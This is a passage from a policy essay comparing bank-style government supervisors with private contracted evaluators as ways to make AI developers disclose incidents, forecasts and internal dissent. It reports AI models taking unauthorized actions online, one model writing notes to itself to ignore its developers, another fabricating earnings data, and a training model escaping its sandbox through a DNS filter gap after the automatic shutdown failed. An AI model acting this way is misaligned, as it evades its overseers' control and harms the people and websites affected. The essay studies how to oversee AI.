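Developers' candor depends more on whether an evaluator can punish them than on whether it is private. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body, but like private evaluators it cannot fine developers, and it gets deep access. It also runs its own tests, so it can learn things that nobody has volunteered. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that the institute itself reported unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet during one of its tests.

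Evaluators can also have something to hide. Axios reported that one of Anthropic's incidents happened in an outside party's test environment, where a configuration mistake gave the model internet access. An evaluator describing such an incident has its own reputation to protect.

### What each arrangement protects against

A developer with bad news may fear its regulator, its rivals, lawsuits, investors or thieves. The entries below are inferences from the legal terms described earlier, not findings from a survey of developers.

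| Fear | Official with a bank examiner's powers | Private evaluator under contract |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory action | Remains, since the agency can act on what it hears | Mostly gone, unless the evaluator must report to a regulator |
| Rivals | Small, if the secrecy law works | Small, if the developer can redact |
| Lawsuits | Gone only if legislators create a privilege, which no AI law clearly does | Remains, since a subpoena overrides the contract |
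| Investors | Small, while findings stay secret | Remains, if the evaluator publishes |
| Theft | Remains if copies leave the developer's systems | The same |

How much each fear matters depends on the information.

### Model internals

Developers have given fairly generous access to their models' workings when the recipient could not punish them. Four developers gave METR unedited reasoning traces, and CAISI has tested models with their safeguards removed. This access depends less on developers' candor than other kinds do, because a tester who can run a model and read its reasoning will see some problems that nobody mentions.

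Candor matters when a developer's staff know where to look for a problem and outsiders don't. Suppose engineers discover that a flaw in training rewarded a model for leaving suspicious plans out of its written reasoning. An outsider could read thousands of traces without noticing anything odd, even though an engineer could explain the flaw in a minute. A private evaluator would probably be more likely to hear about it than a government supervisor, because the engineer would be describing a research problem to other researchers, and telling the supervisor might delay the model.

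Developers mainly fear that their weights and training methods will be stolen or will help rivals. Either arrangement can reduce those fears if the outsiders work on the developer's own machines and take nothing away. Most safety reviews also don't require access to the training algorithm, which may be what a rival wants most.

The supervisor's advantage is that the developer cannot withdraw access. When Anthropic dropped METR's planned check on how the company divided its computing power, METR had no way to insist on the check.

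### Capability forecasts

A developer's private forecast of its next model's capabilities is useful to rivals and investors, and it may also give a regulator a reason to act. Wills lists early knowledge of this kind among the benefits of supervision, because officials could learn of advances that a developer had not yet made public.

But a deliberately low forecast is hard to catch, because a developer whose model crosses a danger threshold it was predicted to stay below can say it was surprised. German banks understated the risk of their loans when the estimates determined how much capital they needed. A supervisor that could delay training because of a forecast would give developers a similar reason to understate the danger. A developer might also make fewer forecasts, like the bank that chose the rough study.

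METR saw forecasts for a future Anthropic model and had no power to hold that model back. Here the developer seems likely to be more candid under the contract, even though readers of METR's report could not see most of the evidence.

A supervisor could narrow the gap by comparing each developer's forecasts with later results. Developers release new models every few months, so the supervisor would soon have several forecasts to check. If a developer's forecasts were always too low, it could stop relying on them. Developers would forecast more honestly if the supervisor used their forecasts to decide where to look and waited for test results before restricting anything.

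### Incidents and near misses

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehavior by its models (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, a model searched public code for exposed passwords to online services and made up earnings data when it could not get the real figures. In another, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own summaries telling itself to ignore messages from developers. The earliest case dated from October 2025, and the public learned of it about 11 months later, though OpenAI may not have recognized it at once.

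OpenAI also promised to publish future cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, have no fixed deadline. These commitments go beyond what SB 53 requires, but OpenAI decides which cases qualify and can change the policy.

Developers have more reasons to fear being candid about incidents than about models. A victim may sue, a regulator may investigate, and investors may wonder what else has gone wrong. A contract with an evaluator removes few of these fears, and the developer can limit what the evaluator examines, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach.

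A supervisor is better placed to get candor because it can require developers to report and can search the logs of one that reports nothing, which makes concealment riskier. But a duty to report might, on its own, produce only the short, lawyerly form that California gets now. To hear about near misses, a supervisor would also need to offer leniency and protection from lawsuits.

Under either arrangement, a developer can disclose only what it knows. In July, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the incident to its own testing, KQED reported. An overseer that required OpenAI to search its test logs regularly might have learned more from the company that week than one that only waited for reports.

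### Internal dissent

A company might not pass on its employees' objections even when it is honest about everything else. Managers may not have heard them, or may consider the argument settled. They may also worry that a plaintiff will use a written warning to prove that the company knew of a danger.

Employees mainly fear dismissal. Under OpenAI's September procedure, any employee can flag a suspected incident, and one who thinks it should be public but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership, though not to anyone outside the company.

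A supervisor could interview employees without their managers present, and a law could protect those employees from retaliation, as one already does for bank staff. A contract can include a promise not to punish anyone for talking to the evaluator, but after OpenAI's October dismissals, employees would have reason to want stronger protection.

One advantage of private evaluators is that some have friends at AI companies, as some METR employees do. These friendships are bad for independence, as critics point out, but people tell friends things they would not tell an official. An evaluator might hear that a team is unhappy with a safety decision well before anyone is willing to write it down.

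A supervisor with unlimited access could also suppress the dissent it wanted to find. Financial firms bar staff from using personal messaging for work so that supervisors can read the record. If AI researchers knew that officials might read their messages, some would argue in person instead. An overseer would probably learn more from confidential interviews than from reading everyone's messages.

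### Where banking is a poor guide

The two classic reasons for keeping bank supervisors' findings secret are to prevent runs and to encourage candor. Only candor applies to AI developers, because they have no depositors. A company that sells shares to the public also has to tell investors about serious risks. The law kept supervisors' findings from SVB's investors, but it would be hard to justify doing the same to buyers of OpenAI's shares when no run is possible.

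AI evaluators also lack the established measures of risk that bank examiners have. This makes a slanted answer harder to catch and an honest one riskier to give. A bank that admits to late loans can at least guess what will happen to its rating, but an AI developer cannot tell how an official will interpret an ambiguous test.

AI developers' secrets are also worth more to a thief than banks' are. Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, while stolen examination files can embarrass a bank or expose weaknesses in its computers. Wills acknowledges that hackers could target supervisors. If developers feared an agency's security as much as American banks feared the OCC's in 2025, a strict secrecy law would not reassure them. The agency would have to work without copies of the weights and read the most sensitive files at the developer's offices.

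The secrecy rules of bank supervision are hardest to copy where AI incidents harm outsiders. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of cases since July in which its agents took unauthorized actions online. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some the agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users. The owner of a hacked website needs to know about the hack to fix the vulnerability. A rule that kept incidents secret from victims would make developers more candid with the supervisor but harm the victims. An AI law would therefore need an exception that lets victims be told, even if it made developers slower to admit some incidents.

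### One escape and who would have heard about it

On September 20, 2026, OpenAI was training a model on an information-search task. The model was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it found a gap in OpenAI's filter on the Domain Name System, which turns website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to send queries to a public chatbot.

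Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI published a technical report on Friday, September 25. It stopped training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models while it checked the repair and looked for other gaps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the whole pause from September 20 to October 1.

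No American law seems to have required that report. SB 53 would have applied only if the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, and an unfiltered address lookup is not obviously deception. The law also sets a high threshold for a catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California State Assembly. New York's law had not taken effect. The federal government was still designing a process for reviewing models before release. In August, companies did not yet know who would review the models or how long it would take, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

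OpenAI had its own new policy, which it had announced four days before the escape. September 25 was the fifth business day, within the six-day limit for simple cases.

The table compares California's law with two hypothetical overseers. Both hypothetical columns are inference, as is the judgment that SB 53 did not apply.

| | California, under SB 53 | Supervisor with bank-style powers (hypothetical) | Private evaluator under contract (hypothetical) |
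|---|---|---|---|
| When it would have heard | By October 5 if the law applied, which it probably did not | By about September 22, if it borrowed the banks' 36-hour rule and extended it to escapes | Whenever the contract required, perhaps never |
| Duty on OpenAI | Probably none | A legal duty to report and to answer questions | Only what OpenAI had agreed to |
| Protection for OpenAI | Exemption from records requests for a required report, but no special shield in lawsuits | Secrecy, plus a privilege if legislators added one | A promise of confidentiality, which a subpoena could override |
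| What it could have done | Review the report | Demand logs from other runs, question engineers and keep training stopped | Study what OpenAI provided and publish its view |

A supervisor would have learned the basic facts about three days before the public. It would have gained more from being able to ask what else had happened. That same week, the research firm Transluce said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not answered Kahn's request for comment on this when his article appeared. A supervisor could have required an answer and checked it against the logs, while a private evaluator could have done so only if OpenAI had agreed to extend the evaluator's work to that weekend.

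Either overseer might have helped before the escape. OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training run was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. An outsider who read it in advance could have asked how OpenAI tested that assumption. Skill at finding gaps in computer networks would have mattered more for this than legal powers.

The supervisor's power to keep training stopped could have made OpenAI less candid. OpenAI decided for itself when the repair was good enough. If an official had to agree, reporting the next escape could lead to a pause of unknown length, and staff might be slower to classify something odd as an escape.

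OpenAI's report shows that a developer can be quick and fairly open about an embarrassing failure without secrecy or a legal duty. But the circumstances were unusual. Transluce was finding OpenAI's agents from the outside, and California's attorney general was investigating the July breach. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that on the same Friday, OpenAI said it was reviewing incidents involving federal websites, and it warned the agencies concerned. A company under that much scrutiny has good reason to expect outsiders to discover what it hides, and it may be less open about an escape when there is less scrutiny.

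### Designs that combine the two

The simplest combination is for a supervisor to appoint private evaluators, as British regulators do with skilled persons. But developers, like firms under the British system, would have little reason to be franker with the evaluator than with the supervisor, because the evaluator would pass everything on.

California has started to build a system of private auditors. Two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September set criteria for designating independent verification organizations and create a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The laws should make it harder for a developer to hire a lenient friend as its auditor. But an audit of compliance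 with SB 53 would mostly check whether the developer had followed a framework it wrote itself.

California's November recommendations go further. The Governor wants the state to set baseline standards, require independent testing through training, development and deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Mandatory testing would cover developers that now refuse evaluators. For candor alone, the shutdown power is a drawback because it makes reporting an escape promptly riskier for a developer. It would add less risk if the state used it only after a developer had failed to stop a dangerous model.

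OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes strengthening public institutions so that they can test models before release and support independent assessments. That would build on the access developers already give, but it would do less to reveal incidents and dissent, which an overseer can rarely discover by testing a finished model.

A design aimed only at candor would separate the people who hear bad news from the people who punish. A law would guarantee an evaluator access to the developer and keep what the evaluator learned out of lawsuits, as American law does for inspections of audit firms. The evaluator would keep an admission confidential while the developer fixed the problem, but would tell the supervisor if the developer missed a deadline. The supervisor could inspect at any time and would penalize concealment heavily. Any danger to outsiders would have to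 be reported at once to them and to the supervisor.

Under the earlier illustrative figures, the developer would lose 2 by telling such an evaluator about a problem and would risk the supervisor's penalty of 50 by concealing it. It would then volunteer the problem if it saw at least a 4% chance of discovery, compared with 17% for a supervisor that keeps secrets and 29% for an evaluator with no supervisor behind it. If the developer did not expect to fix the problem in time, it would also have to factor in the supervisor's response, and the threshold would return to about 17%. The design would therefore help most with problems like the gap in OpenAI's filter, which the company believed it could close in days, and much less with a model whose aims nobody knew how to correct.

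Developers would be candid only if they believed the evaluator would keep their admissions confidential. A prosecutor who obtained the evaluator's notes in the first year could damage that trust as badly as the release of pilots' reports did in Denmark, and amending the law would not easily restore it.
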